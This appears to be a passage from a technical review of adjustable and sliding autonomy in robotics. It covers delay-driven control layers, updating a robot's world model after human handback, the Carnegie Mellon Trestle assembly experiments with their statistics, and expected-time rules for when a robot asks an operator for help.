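A person on Earth cannot respond in time to a problem that develops within one signal round trip. A rover driving at 4 centimeters per second covers about 10 centimeters during the 2.6-second round trip to the Moon, but nearly 100 meters during a 40-minute round trip to Mars. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five people working in space robotics. One described a mission whose operations lasted only a few minutes but whose signal lag was an hour or more, so no one on Earth could intervene in time. Delay also affects crewed missions. Fong (2021), in *Autonomous Systems and Robotics*, expects mission control to concentrate on strategic planning when astronauts are on Mars, and to leave urgent problems to the crew and their software.

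The teams with the longest delays have often sent the most detailed commands. Jetter and colleagues explain that Curiosity's drivers could choose among three levels of control: specifying how far each wheel should turn, driving along set arcs, or giving a destination and letting the rover choose the path. A long list of wheel commands needs only one wait, just as a single goal does, so a long delay does not rule out the first option. Such a list works well if the ground is firm, the drivers have good images, and the rover can stop when a reading goes outside its limits.

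As signal delay grows, either the robot has to do more of its own checking or the person has to be more certain in advance. Detailed commands depend on the person's certainty, so they are slow to prepare. They also become riskier as the list gets longer, because an early error can invalidate everything after it. A higher-level command is safer only if the robot can recognize such an error. If the robot can't tell sand from rock, an instruction to reach the next hill may be more dangerous than a list of wheel turns written by someone who has studied photographs of the terrain.

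The length of contact also matters. Kontur-2 achieved its 30-millisecond delay by transmitting directly between the station and the ground, which limited each session to the roughly 8 minutes the station was in view. The relay satellites used for later experiments had a much longer delay but allowed work to continue for hours. The direct link may be better for a delicate grasp, but a long assembly job needs the relay. Contact is even more limited for Mars rovers, whose teams usually send a plan once per Martian day. A rover that stops in the morning to request instructions may lose the rest of the day, even if a signal's round trip takes only 20 minutes.

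Limited bandwidth usually favors higher layers, since a task command and a short report need far less data than continuous video and force readings. Schmaus and colleagues say their system could lower its video resolution or frame rate to suit the connection. Limited computing power can instead favor lower layers. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees said that space hardware lacked the computing power for some complex autonomous software, which leaves people to make the decisions that software would have made, however long the delay.

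Interviewees also disagreed about whether people make a system safer. One worried about operators "grabbing the stick" and burning all the propellant. Another valued having someone on the ground verify what a satellite had sensed, because failures are so costly. The same person described a company that let people abort an operation in order to increase trust in the system, although an abort at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous. Five interviews can't show how common these views are, but badly timed aborts are a serious problem for any delayed link, because the robot may have reached a stage where stopping is worse than continuing by the time the command arrives.

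The cost of developing autonomy can settle the choice of layer before these other factors do. One interviewee described the problem with autonomy as "spending $100 to save a nickel," and some others doubted that it was worth developing for a single mission. If a robot has to turn one bolt on the Moon, an operator can move and wait for two minutes. The same development cost is much easier to justify for a rover that will drive and take measurements every day for years.

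## Handing control back and correcting the robot's picture of the world

When a person gives control back, the robot has to continue a task that someone else has partly done. Its memory may list a cover as bolted when the bolts are loose, or place a tool where it was ten minutes ago. In 1997, Kortenkamp and colleagues called this the context registration problem, which they defined as keeping track of the state of the world, which tasks are finished, and how the other people and robots on the job see the situation. The robot needs to track how others see the situation because a person who thinks it saw them move a tool has no reason to mention the move.

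A person's work can make the robot's memory wrong in at least three ways:

- They leave a step undone. For example, they forget to secure a fastener that the robot will later rely on.
- They finish the step but change something else, such as the angle at which a tool is lying. Kortenkamp and colleagues thought such side effects were less drastic but probably more common.
- They do the work in a different order. Suppose the robot is due to tighten the two maintenance bolts inside the TaskBoard's bay before the cover goes back on. If a person replaces the cover first, the camera can no longer see the bolts.

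Checking whether each step has reached its goal would reveal the loose fastener but not the tilted tool. A change of order often does no harm if the software keeps a list of the remaining steps instead of a place in a fixed sequence. Bonasso and colleagues' shuttle-arm tracker kept such a list for the joint tests. Skipped steps are harder to handle. The tracker only monitored the work, so it could stop waiting after a time limit for the brake checks that the crew skipped, but a robot about to drive the arm would have to decide whether to run them itself.

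### The wrong gripper in StationWorld

In one of Kortenkamp and colleagues' StationWorld examples, a person takes over to grasp a light with the simulated robot's left arm but commands the right arm by mistake, and its gripper closes on a fire extinguisher.

The sequencer is waiting for an event that reports a grasp by the left arm. The right arm's grasp does not trigger this event, so the task does not advance. The person sees the mistake and closes the left gripper on the light, which triggers the event. The person then hands the rest of the task to the robot, which stows the light in a pouch.

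The robot's record of the task is correct throughout, but its right gripper is still holding a fire extinguisher. The event could not detect this because it monitored only the left arm. The programmers had anticipated the mistake, so when they added the human version of the grasp to the RAP, they included camera scans of the other arms the person could have used. The scans update the robot's memory with the extinguisher's new location. When the person later tells the robot to empty that arm, it puts the extinguisher in the pouch, the default place for held items other than tools.

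The example illustrates the design well, but it simulates an error that the programmers expected. If the person had knocked the extinguisher loose with the arm instead of grasping it, scans of the grippers would have found nothing. The person also had to notice the wrong arm without help. The robot avoided continuing too soon by waiting for the right event, but it did not warn anyone that something else had happened.

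### Ways to correct the robot's memory

The 3T team tried or proposed several ways to keep the robot's memory accurate:

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch the person with the events used for the robot's own actions | Very little, because the events already exist | Anything those events do not monitor |
| Watch with a different sensor, such as a camera | New software and testing | Anything out of view |
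| At handback, check only what the person's actions could have changed | Programmers' time to work out the likely changes | Changes nobody predicted |
| Scan the whole area at regular intervals | Robot and camera time, even if nothing has changed | Hidden objects and changes since the last scan |
| Look up an object when the robot next needs it | One search for each use | Changes to objects the robot does not look up |
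| Ask the person | The person's time and attention | Mistakes the person did not notice |

The robot checked only the likely changes, which kept the update manageable. If the person had used a grasp RAP, for example, the robot verified the state of all its arms, not just the one that was supposed to move. Programmers had to choose these checks for each RAP. Kortenkamp and colleagues hoped the planner would eventually reduce this work by generating a recovery plan for each situation.

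Sometimes the robot can only find out what has changed by asking people, because it may have no sensor for it. But people may not know what the robot needs to be told. Kortenkamp and colleagues suggested showing them the robot's current memory and using the goal tests of the steps assigned to them to decide what to ask. "Are both cover bolts tight?" is a better question than "What did you do?" because the next step depends on whether the bolts are tight. They also suggested logging what the robot observed during manual work, to help people find errors and omissions in its memory.

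A shared plan can prevent some of these errors. Dorais and colleagues argue that when crew and robots work from one plan, each can tell what the others are doing, so there is less to correct when people hand back control.

### From regular scans to lookup on demand

In the first phase of their adjustable autonomy work, the team used periodic camera scans of the work area. By 1999, they had replaced these with a RAP called "locate," because scans could be slow and resource-intensive. Kortenkamp and colleagues explain that the robot runs "locate" on an item it needs if the recorded location is old, or if an operation fails and the item may have moved. In some cases, "locate" also checks whether the item works.

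Suppose a full scan takes 30 seconds and finding one item takes 3. Scanning every five minutes takes six minutes of each hour, and a recorded location can still be almost five minutes out of date. If the robot handles 20 items in that hour, looking up each one when it is needed takes one minute in total, and each location is only seconds old when the robot uses it.

However, lookup finds only what the robot is looking for. "Locate" would not search for a toolbox that someone has left in the arm's path, because the robot doesn't need the toolbox. If an item has moved but its recorded location still counts as recent, the robot may discover the change only by failing to grasp the item. That is acceptable for a battery with a sturdy handle, but not for something fragile.

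The right age limit depends on the object. *Motion Belief Action* (2026) describes a robot that keeps a probability distribution for how often people move each object in its map. In the simplest model of this kind, people move an object at random at an average rate λ, and the chance that it is still in place after time t is

P = e^(−λt)

If people move a wrench once an hour on average, the chance that it is still where the robot last saw it is 85% after ten minutes and 37% after an hour. For a cabinet that they move once a year, the chance is still above 99% after a day. The robot should therefore look for the wrench almost every time it needs it, and can usually rely on its memory of where the cabinet is.

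Immediately after a handback, though, a record's age is a poor guide to its accuracy, because someone has just been working in the area. It would be safer for the robot to treat the recorded location of everything the person could have reached as out of date, and to find each item again when it needs it. The robot would also have to check its path for new obstacles. The TaskBoard software already did something similar. It checked the state of the world before resuming and then used "locate" during the task.

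### Who is in control during a transfer

During a transfer, the person and the software may both be sending commands to the motors. The TaskBoard's sequencer avoided a conflict by safely stopping its own task first. This works well for a planned takeover, but someone trying to prevent a collision may not have time to wait.

*I3L* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from human corrections, gives the person authority much faster. On a single arm, touching the controls or moving a joystick puts the person in command immediately. On a larger robot, the same action transfers both arms, both grippers, the torso and the base together, and the software shifts from its own commands to the person's over two seconds to avoid a jump. Two seconds is a long time if the robot is about to hit something.

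Learned robot policies add another difficulty because they often produce several actions at a time. One robot described below executes actions in groups of 16 at 15 per second, so just over a second of movement may still be queued when a person intervenes. *HELP* (2026) deletes the queued actions as soon as a takeover begins, then holds the robot in standby until the operator's virtual-reality controls are synchronized.

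Old actions are also a problem when control returns to the robot, because the software computed them for the scene before the person intervened. In *I3L*, after the person lets go, the single arm holds still until the policy makes a new prediction from the corrected state.

In the 91-day life-support test, the control software left manual commands in place and adjusted when engineers took a sensor out of the control loop to calibrate or repair it. Without this adjustment, a sensor on a workbench could have caused the software to change the gas supply to a sealed chamber.

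Some protections should stay on while a person is in control, such as the TaskBoard's joint limits. Dorais and colleagues describe another example in an imagined day at a Mars base. A crew member replaces a wick in the water processor by hand while the control software keeps running, and the software warns them if they have not turned off the evaporator first. When a person is within reach of a robot, the priority is to keep the robot still. In *HELP*, one worker operates robots remotely while another resets the objects on the work surface, and the software locks the robot during the reset.

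### Returning control too early, or not at all

If a robot uses the same threshold to request help and to take control back, control can switch back and forth between it and the person. *AutoIntervene* (2026) tested this with a robot that had to pick up a box by its lid. After someone moved the box and the grasp failed, the operator put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid. With a single threshold, a small rise in the risk score just after the robot resumed could return control to the operator. *AutoIntervene* therefore uses separately calibrated criteria for requesting help and for resuming. For example, a robot might ask for help when its risk score rises above 0.7 but resume only when the score falls below 0.3.

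Before resuming, it also checks whether the scene resembles earlier successful runs and whether the policy's proposed action resembles the actions that worked in them. The second check is needed because the policy may still propose the wrong action after the scene looks normal again, even if the robot perceives the box accurately.

The opposite problem occurred at Carnegie Mellon University, where three robots assembled a frame with occasional human help. Sellner, Heger and colleagues (2006) report in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* that operators could not hand a step back if the software had calculated that the operators were better at it. The software would repeat the calculation, probably get the same result and return the step to the operator. One solution the researchers considered was to let the operator assign the next attempt to the robot.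 Operators also rarely gave up control voluntarily, so the software relied mainly on time limits to request it back.

A good handback gets the robot ready for its next step as well as allowing it to move. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes a procedure for this in a system where a vision-language model, rather than a person, takes over from the robot's policy. The model positions the robot so that the target is visible and within reach, keeps hold of anything already in the gripper, and repeats the instruction for the current step. It then lets the policy act for a short time and checks for progress. A human operator could follow the same procedure, and checking for progress would give them a chance to catch a bad handback early.

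### When the person does more than the assigned step

The Carnegie Mellon robots could stay coordinated while a person controlled one of them because they monitored results. The operator could use the crane to brace a joint of the frame in any way they liked, and a camera robot watched until the joint was secure. A third robot then approached with the beam, as it would have if the crane had worked autonomously.

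This worked only while the operator kept fairly close to the plan. Sellner and colleagues report that the team would lose coordination if the operator did additional tasks first, undid earlier work or otherwise changed the plan. The monitors mainly checked whether expected steps had been completed, so they could not interpret an unexpected one. To handle such changes, the robots would need to recognize what the operator was doing, predict the operator's plan and make a new one together. Sellner and colleagues left these as open research questions.

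A robot may recognize a person's action but still not be able to determine which stage of the job the person has reached. *Robust Assembly State Reasoning from Action Recognition for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a job with several screws, in which the robot reliably recognizes that someone is driving in a screw.

Another approach is to compare the scene before and after. *Visual Task Modeling and Automated Planning for Humanoid Robots in Education* (2026) describes a robot for teaching students with autism. A language model uses photographs to work out which objects have moved between containers. The plan is an unordered set of actions, so the robot can remove the ones the student has completed and suggest another. This avoids errors about order only because the order doesn't affect the result.

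### Inferring human work on a timber frame

Order does matter in construction. Chen and Deng (2026), in *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning*, developed a system for people and robots building a 27-part timber frame. It uses camera images and the design drawings to sort the parts into an installed set I and an uninstalled set U. The parts available to install next are

T = {v in U such that every prerequisite of v is in I}

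If a part is no longer listed as uninstalled and no robot's work explains the change, the system infers that a person intervened. It then chooses a workable plan that reassigns as few of the available parts as possible. Suppose one robot is about to install the left stud of a wall and another the right stud, but a person installs the right stud first. The system can leave the left stud with its robot and find new work only for the other robot. Planning from scratch might needlessly give the left stud to the other robot.

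Like the Carnegie Mellon monitors, this method does not depend on how the person did the work, but it can also handle steps that nobody assigned to that person. However, a mistake by the vision system can look like a human intervention. Chen and Deng report 97% accuracy in identifying the state of the assembly. If that figure applies to each part separately and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 27 parts right is 44%. The installed set also doesn't record the quality of the work. A stud that someone has propped up temporarily may look the same as one they have nailed in place.

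### Undoing a finished step

Robots can also fail to notice that a person has undone a completed task. In experiments for *PRTS* (2026), people moved objects during or after a robot's task. In one case, they returned one of three gears to its starting position after the robot had assembled them all. The *PRTS* system recovered consistently, while a comparison policy often treated the task as complete and did not return to the earlier steps. Each task had only about five such trials.

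In *REMM*, Senthilkumaran, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2026) address this by storing each conclusion with the facts that support it. Suppose a robot puts a block in a bowl and moves the bowl to the end of a table. Its memory contains two observed facts, that the block is in the bowl and that the bowl is at the end of the table. It concludes from these that the block is at the end of the table and marks the job as complete.

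If a person then takes the block out of the bowl, the software withdraws its conclusion about the block's location and its record that the job is complete. It keeps the bowl's location, which does not depend on the block, and the event log still shows that the robot once put the block in the bowl. A withdrawn conclusion no longer has support but may still be true, since the person may have put the block down right beside the bowl.

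The software accepts a new visual relation only if two observations agree on it, each with a confidence score of at least 0.8. It never accepts a change just because an object disappears from view, since something may be blocking the camera. The robot finishes its current action before starting a repair. If the repair involves the same objects as that action, the robot does it next; otherwise, the repair goes to the end of the queue.

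Senthilkumaran and colleagues ran 51 physical trials across several tasks, some with help from an operator. In the trials where someone disrupted the work, their system averaged 91% task progress, compared with 57% for the best alternative. This is encouraging for deliberate disruptions of known kinds. Designers still have to specify which facts support which conclusions, much as the 3T programmers had to predict what each manual step might change. But a rule about objects in containers covers every way a person might remove one, so designers need less foresight than if they wrote a separate check for each possible mistake.

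### Asking the operator for a report

Language models make it easier for people to tell a robot what they have done. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two robots collecting trash, one with an arm and one that carried a box. When the arm robot failed to find or grasp something, the language model planning the task could request help. The operator did the step remotely and described the result in a sentence, for example that a towel was now on top of the other robot. The model then used that report to plan the next actions.

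Twelve people each used three versions of the system for up to 25 minutes, with six pieces of trash to collect:

| Version | Average pieces collected |
| --- | --- |
| Person controls both robots throughout | 2.7 |
| Robots request help and receive a report | 1.6 |
| Robots work alone | 0 |

When working alone, the arm robot sometimes dropped an object without detecting the loss and kept searching for it. Human help clearly got the robots past such failures. The difference between full manual control and help on request was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 12 participants could easily have missed a real difference. All participants used the three versions in the same order, so they had already practiced controlling the robots before they tried the version with requests.

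Hasegawa and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate the effect of replanning from the effect of having a person pick up the trash, so it is unclear how much the operators' reports contributed. To measure this contribution, they could have operators fix every failure but pass on their reports in only half the trials, chosen at random.

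## Sliding autonomy in teams of assembly robots

An operator with one robot can usually watch it closely enough to know when to step in. With three robots that is much harder, and while the operator controls one, the other two have to determine whether to wait or carry on. Researchers on Carnegie Mellon's Trestle project worked on both problems with the frame-building robots whose operators had trouble handing steps back. They called their approach sliding autonomy because they thought "adjustable" suggested a level set before the work starts, although Dorais and colleagues had already defined adjustable autonomy to include changes during a task.

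The long-term goal was to build structures like kilometer-wide solar arrays in orbit, with many robot teams and a few people on Earth. In the laboratory, the job was to join four beams and four connectors, called nodes, into a square. Sellner and colleagues gave each robot a separate role:

- The Crane lowered a hollow square frame over a node to hold it still.
- The Mobile Manipulator, an arm on a wheeled base, carried the beams with an electromagnet and pushed their ends into the nodes.
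- The Roving Eye, a wheeled robot with a pair of cameras on a swiveling mount, tracked the positions of the other robots and the parts.

The nodes stood on casters to roughly imitate conditions in space, so a node could roll away if the Crane wasn't bracing it. For each side of the square, the Crane braced one node while the Mobile Manipulator inserted one end of the beam. The Crane and the Roving Eye then moved to the other end, where the robots repeated the process.

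Only the Roving Eye had sensors that could see the surroundings. On the Mobile Manipulator, the beam the robot was carrying might have blocked a camera's view. The researchers put barcodes on all the important objects so that the Roving Eye could identify and locate them. But when the Roving Eye lost sight of a barcode, the robot relying on that object's position had no other information to guide its movements.

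### Syndicate

The team's software architecture, Syndicate, had the same three layers as 3T, and its skill layer was based on 3T's. The main addition was that each layer could communicate with the same layer on the other robots.

The robots used these connections at two levels to dock a beam. The Roving Eye's skill layer sent position measurements straight to the Mobile Manipulator's skill layer, so the two robots formed a single control loop, with the camera on one and the arm on the other. Sending every measurement up through one robot's sequencer and down through the other's would probably have made the loop too slow to guide the arm. The sequencers kept the Roving Eye from leaving for the next corner until the Mobile Manipulator had finished.

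The design included a planner, but *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, a 2007 summary of the project by Simmons, Singh and colleagues, still listed it as future work. Without a planner, the sequencers followed a fixed order of tasks. They could retry a failed task but could not switch to a different method or route, so when retrying didn't work, only a person could come up with a new approach.

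### Separating action from monitoring

In 3T, a person could take over the action in a step while the software watched for the result. Syndicate also allowed the reverse. It split nearly every task in the sequencer into an action part, which moved the robot, and a monitoring part, which detected failures and decided when the task was complete. Either part could go to the person, which gives four combinations:

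| Who acts | Who monitors | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot | Robot | Ordinary autonomous assembly |
| Robot | Person | Docking a beam when the software can't tell whether it is fully inserted |
| Person | Robot | Searching for a barcode that the Roving Eye has lost |
| Person | Person | Teleoperation |

The robots performed the docking movements well but were less good at recognizing when they had finished. The final clearance between beam and node was about the size of the Roving Eye's measurement errors, so the software could fail to distinguish a beam that had jammed just short of its final position from one that was fully inserted. A person could often tell the difference from other clues in the video. The person was looking through the same robot's cameras, so this advantage came from interpreting the picture better.

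The visual search had the opposite problem. The software moved the camera in a blind grid pattern, whereas a person who knew the workspace layout could guess where the missing object was. But the person couldn't easily tell when the software had detected a barcode, because one that is obvious to a human may be too small or too oblique for the software to read. So the person steered the camera and the software decided when the search had succeeded. Control of movement was also divided, with the person controlling only the swiveling mount while the Roving Eye's base stayed under automatic control. When the search ended, the software returned the mount to its previous mode.

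Monitoring alone is much less demanding for a person than teleoperation, because they don't have to control an arm through a video feed. But when the person does the monitoring, the software has no independent check on the result, as with the manual steps that people confirmed in NASA's procedures. If the person performs only the action, the software can still check the result, so this is the safer choice wherever the software can recognize success reliably.

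However, the split applied to whole tasks, and a person could help only by doing one of the parts. Simmons and colleagues wanted to add smaller interventions, such as telling a robot to use node B instead of node A, or to build the left side first. An operator could then correct a bad choice in a few seconds and let the robot do the work.

### Who could start a switch

The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project page *TRESTLE* lists three ways for the operator to get control: the designers assign certain tasks to a person in advance, the operator takes over during the work, or the software hands over a task after a failure. The researchers built two modes that differed in which of these they allowed.

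In the system-initiative mode, only the software could start a switch. It requested help if a robot was in trouble, or if past performance suggested that the operator would finish the task sooner. This mode suited an operator who had other work to do. In the mixed-initiative mode, the software could still request help, but the operator could also take over the action or monitoring part of a task at any time. An operator who was watching could therefore prevent an error the robots hadn't noticed.

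### The four-mode experiment

Sellner and colleagues compared the two modes with full autonomy and full teleoperation. Each run consisted of building one side of the square, because a pilot study had found no significant difference in time between the sides. Two people each did 48 runs in random order, and the autonomous runs brought the total to 120.

| Mode | Runs | What the person did |
| --- | --- | --- |
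| Autonomous | 24 | Nothing |
| System-initiative | 16 per person | Worked on another task with the screen and video off until a sound signaled a request for help |
| Mixed-initiative | 20 per person | Watched constantly and took over whenever they thought they could finish a task faster |
| Teleoperation | 12 per person | Controlled all three robots |

The operator sat facing away from the robots. The screen showed video from one of the Roving Eye's cameras and drawings of the relative positions of the parts. The operator used a puck-shaped controller to move the robots in all six degrees of freedom. After each run, the operator rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

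Teleoperation took an average of 729 seconds for one operator and 911 for the other. The three modes with some autonomy averaged between 437 and 492 seconds. The fastest run was autonomous, at just over 300 seconds. One operator took more than 800 seconds in many teleoperated runs, longer than in any of their runs with autonomy.

Success rates went the other way. The robots completed 75% of the autonomous runs, and the two people averaged 96% in teleoperation. The sliding modes generally fell in between, with mixed initiative above system initiative. The gap would be wider for a complete square if each of the four sides succeeded or failed independently and one failure ruined the square. The robots would then finish 32% of squares autonomously (0.75^4), and a teleoperator would finish 85% (0.96^4).

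Teleoperation involved about twice the workload of the sliding modes. Sellner and colleagues concluded that sliding autonomy combined the speed of autonomous operation with much of the reliability of human control, at a tolerable workload. The averages broadly support this, with three exceptions.

The most important is that the first operator's success rate in the system-initiative mode was no better than the robots' own. The researchers explain that this mode can help only with failures the software recognizes. Suppose the robots succeed in a fraction a of runs, the software recognizes a fraction d of the remaining cases in time, and the person rescues a fraction h of those. The success rate is then

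a + (1 − a) × d × h

With a at 0.75 and h at 0.9, software that recognizes half of the failures raises the success rate to 86%. If it recognizes only a tenth, the rate is 77%, and 16 runs are too few to distinguish that from 75%. A skilled operator makes little difference then, because the software rarely calls them.

The same operator also took slightly longer on average with mixed initiative than with system initiative, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that an overeager operator may have taken over tasks that the robots would have done faster. The instructions encouraged this by telling operators to look for chances to save time rather than for errors to prevent.

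The third exception was the second operator's workload. The researchers had expected workload to be lowest in the system-initiative mode, but this operator found the mode frustrating and rated its workload high. Sellner and colleagues think the software probably interrupted a strong operator too often, calling them back almost as soon as they had returned to their other task. A weak operator might have complained instead about staying on call with hardly anything to do. The researchers therefore suggest mixed initiative for very skilled operators, who can then manage their own workload, and for robots that fail to detect most of their errors.

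### How far to trust the results

The researchers had planned to use people from outside the project, but after 14 hours of training, these novices were still three times slower than experts. The experiment needed operators roughly as fast as the robots, so two project members took their place. The results therefore come from people who knew the robots and the software well, and who probably knew what the experiment was expected to show. A novice in the system-initiative mode might receive few requests for help, because the software would predict that another autonomous attempt was quicker.

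The samples are also small. The success rates correspond to 18 of 24 autonomous runs and 23 of 24 teleoperated runs. If the two modes were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The result is believable because it fits what the researchers saw the robots do, but this experiment alone does not firmly establish it.

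The average times and workload ratings left out failed runs, which favors the mode that fails most often. If a failed run takes as long as a successful one and the robots then start again, the average time per completed side rises from 438 seconds to 584 for autonomy, but only from a midpoint of 820 seconds to 854 for teleoperation. Autonomy remains faster unless each failure adds more than about 21 minutes, including the time to reset the parts. That would be a long delay in a laboratory, but a bent beam in orbit could cause a much longer one.

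Another weakness is that the two sliding modes differed in how closely the operator watched the robots, as well as in who could start a switch. The operator watched continuously in the mixed-initiative mode, but had a different task and a blank screen in the other. The mixed-initiative mode's higher success rate could have come from the right to intervene, the constant attention or both. A third sliding mode, in which the operator watched constantly but could act only on request, would have helped to separate the two effects.

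The project's other papers report similar results, but they don't provide independent confirmation. In the first series of trials, the Crane held a three-meter beam on a cable while the Roving Eye tracked it and the Mobile Manipulator docked the beam's ends into two stands. *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Assembly by Coordinated Teams* (Brookshire, Singh and Simmons, 2004) compared teleoperation, full autonomy and sliding autonomy on this task. The robots had to coordinate their movements closely because the beam was swinging, but the task had far fewer steps than building the square. A companion paper, *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Coordinated Teams* (2004), already cautioned that a teleoperated team's performance might depend heavily on the operator's skill.

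Heger, Hiatt and colleagues (2005) reported in *Results in Sliding Autonomy for Multi-robot Spatial Assembly* that the two sliding modes were as reliable as teleoperation and as efficient as autonomy. They also described the operator's mental demand as directly proportional to the gain in efficiency. The 2006 results don't fit this simple relationship, since teleoperation was the slowest mode and had by far the highest workload. Heger and Singh (2006) claimed more cautiously in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks* that efficiency approached the autonomous level and reliability came near that of teleoperation. They also used Markov models, which represent a job as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, to study how the abilities of the robots and the operator together determine the team's performance.

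In their 2007 summary, Simmons and colleagues play down the disagreement about workload. They write that operators who only answered requests had a much lower workload than those who watched constantly, but they don't mention the operator who found answering requests frustrating.

By then the team was preparing a harder structure, a grid with 12 beams and 24 docking operations. The parts had to fit to within one or two millimeters, compared with half a centimeter for the square. Even if the robots had kept their 75% success rate for each beam, they would have completed the grid without a failure only about 3% of the time. At 96% per beam, they would have done so 61% of the time.

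### People with larger robot teams

Experiments at Brigham Young University involved many more people but used simulated robots. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) reports four experiments with a total of 80 participants.

In the first, 16 people guided a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. Those who could set way points and turn to the arithmetic were significantly slower to notice that the robot had stopped than those who steered it continuously. An audible alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference. This supports using sound to call operators in the system-initiative mode, but an alarm, like a request for help, works only if the software can detect that the robot is stuck.

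Another experiment showed that people may not use a team of robots as its designers intend. The researchers expected the 23 participants to attend to three robots in turn, guiding each one to a goal. When the maze was complex and the robots needed close attention, participants instead spread the robots out and used whichever was nearest to a new goal. They did better than the researchers' model predicted. Syndicate's fixed order of tasks did not allow this kind of improvisation.

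The last of the four experiments supports the smaller interventions that Simmons and colleagues wanted. Thirty people planned missions in which three robots had to reach their targets at coordinated times while limiting their exposure to danger. Some versions of the interface let people adjust arrival times or acceptable risk, and the software then found the paths. Another version let people choose the paths on a map, which took more work and led to riskier plans. For a closely coordinated team, it may therefore work better for people to set the terms of coordination than to direct individual robots, at least where software can calculate the consequences.

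*On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) describes the closest parallel to the Trestle experiment. One person supervised 200 simulated searchers looking for five missing people, and also had to judge whether items the searchers found belonged to those people. The researchers compared letting the searchers alone, the supervisor alone, or both change the searchers' level of autonomy.

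In the first experiment, with 12 participants, the arrangement made no significant difference to the number of missing people found. The second experiment, with 18 participants, made the searchers slower and less likely to spot anything, so that good human direction mattered more. Shared authority gave the highest estimated probability of success, about 57%. It tied with supervisor-only control in the number of people found, and both did better than leaving the decision to the searchers. Under supervisor-only control, searchers were idle 18% of the time, and the supervisor took an average of 923 simulator steps to judge an item, compared with 550 under shared authority.

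Hardin and Goodrich conclude that shared authority works if people and robots have complementary abilities, the robots can make progress without waiting for a person, and the person can direct many robots quickly. The Trestle robots met the first condition but often not the second. A search hardly slows down when one of 200 searchers waits for instructions, but if the Crane waits for someone to brace a node, the Mobile Manipulator can't insert the beam, so a single unanswered request can stop the entire team. An assembly team needs either a quick response from its operator or other useful work to do while it waits.

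### Construction robots in 2026

Recent construction robots also let a person take individual steps. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, built a two-armed robot that drills holes in a facade, places brackets and drives screws. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and chooses teleoperation, shared control or automatic control separately for each skill. In the shared mode, the work is divided like this:

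| Skill | What the person does | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drilling | Brings the drill near the target | Aligns it precisely and drills |
| Placing a bracket | Guides the large movements | Steadies the bracket and adjusts its angle |
| Driving a screw | Makes the approach and gives the start and stop commands | Aligns the screw and turns it |

The software takes a weighted average of the operator's commands and the automatic ones, as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's telerobots do. The weights stay fixed within each stage and change only at defined events, such as stable contact with the wall. If the operator squeezes a grip button, their command replaces the automatic one. Limits on force, speed and workspace still apply, and an emergency stop overrides everything.

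Chen and colleagues also calculate the share of subtasks that a person controls, which is one third for drilling and for brackets, and two thirds for screws. They warn that quite different divisions of work can produce the same figure. The measure gives a start-and-stop command the same weight as steering the arm, although the command is closer to monitoring in Syndicate's terms.

Ten novices tested the teleoperated and shared modes in a laboratory mock-up, and the robot repeated the tasks automatically. Automatic control performed best when everything was well calibrated. Shared control coped better when disturbances exceeded what the automatic routine could correct, and it gave operators a substantially lower workload than teleoperation. These results are useful support for the Trestle findings because the operators were not experts. But they contributed mainly coarse movements to short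 tasks with one robot, so the experiment does not show that novices could manage a team of three.

*SUBTA* (2026) describes a system that keeps the person in control of two arms throughout an assembly job. The software estimates which task the person is working on, plans the assembly, and helps with visual feedback and small corrections to their movements. Estimating the operator's current task in this way might have helped the Trestle robots cope when an operator departed from the plan.

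Construction in space will take far more steps than building a square of four beams. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) reports that in NASA's ARMADAS project, three robots on Earth built a meter-scale structure from repeated units in about 100 hours of operation, spread over several weeks. It estimates that four robots would need about 139 days to install 4,000 panels, assuming two hours per panel and robots that work productively 60% of the time. If one panel in four needed human help, matching the Trestle robots' failure rate, the robots would ask for help about seven times a day. One person could easily answer these requests, but one that arrived while that person slept could leave a robot, and any others that depended on it, waiting until morning.

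## Deciding when the robot should ask for help

A robot that asks for help too readily uses up the time its autonomy was supposed to save, but one that keeps trying alone can waste even more. A fixed rule, such as calling the operator after two failed attempts, is simple but does not account for the task's difficulty or the operator's skill at it. The software on Carnegie Mellon's Trestle robots instead predicted whether the robot or the person would finish sooner, both when a task began and after each failed attempt.

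### Comparing expected times

Sellner and colleagues had the software calculate how long the task should take if the robot made the next attempt, and how long if the person did. Whoever had the shorter expected time got the attempt. For the robot, the expected time is

E = P × S + (1 − P) × (F + R)

P is the probability that the attempt succeeds, S is the average length of a successful attempt, F is the average length of a failed one, and R is the expected time still needed after a failure. The same formula gives the person's expected time from their own figures. S and F are separate because failures often took much longer than successes.

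After a failure the software chose again, so R was the smaller of the two expected times at that point. A robot that had failed once was more likely to fail again, so P, S and F depended on the number of earlier failures at the task. The software kept separate records for each operator and updated them during the work.

The chain of failures could go on forever, so the software treated an attempt as certain to succeed once the number of earlier failures exceeded the highest in its records. Sellner and colleagues called this assumption optimistic but expected it to have little effect with enough data, because such long runs of failures are rare.

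### Trying again or asking

Suppose a robot has to dock a beam and the software has these records (the numbers are invented):

| Who makes the attempt | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot, first attempt | 0.75 | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Robot, after one failure | 0.40 | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Person, first attempt | 0.95 | 100 seconds | 150 seconds |

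The records go no further, so the software assumes that a third attempt by the robot or a second by the person would succeed. It is easiest to start with the choice after the robot has failed once:

- Robot tries again: 0.40 × 60 + 0.60 × (120 + 60) = 132 seconds
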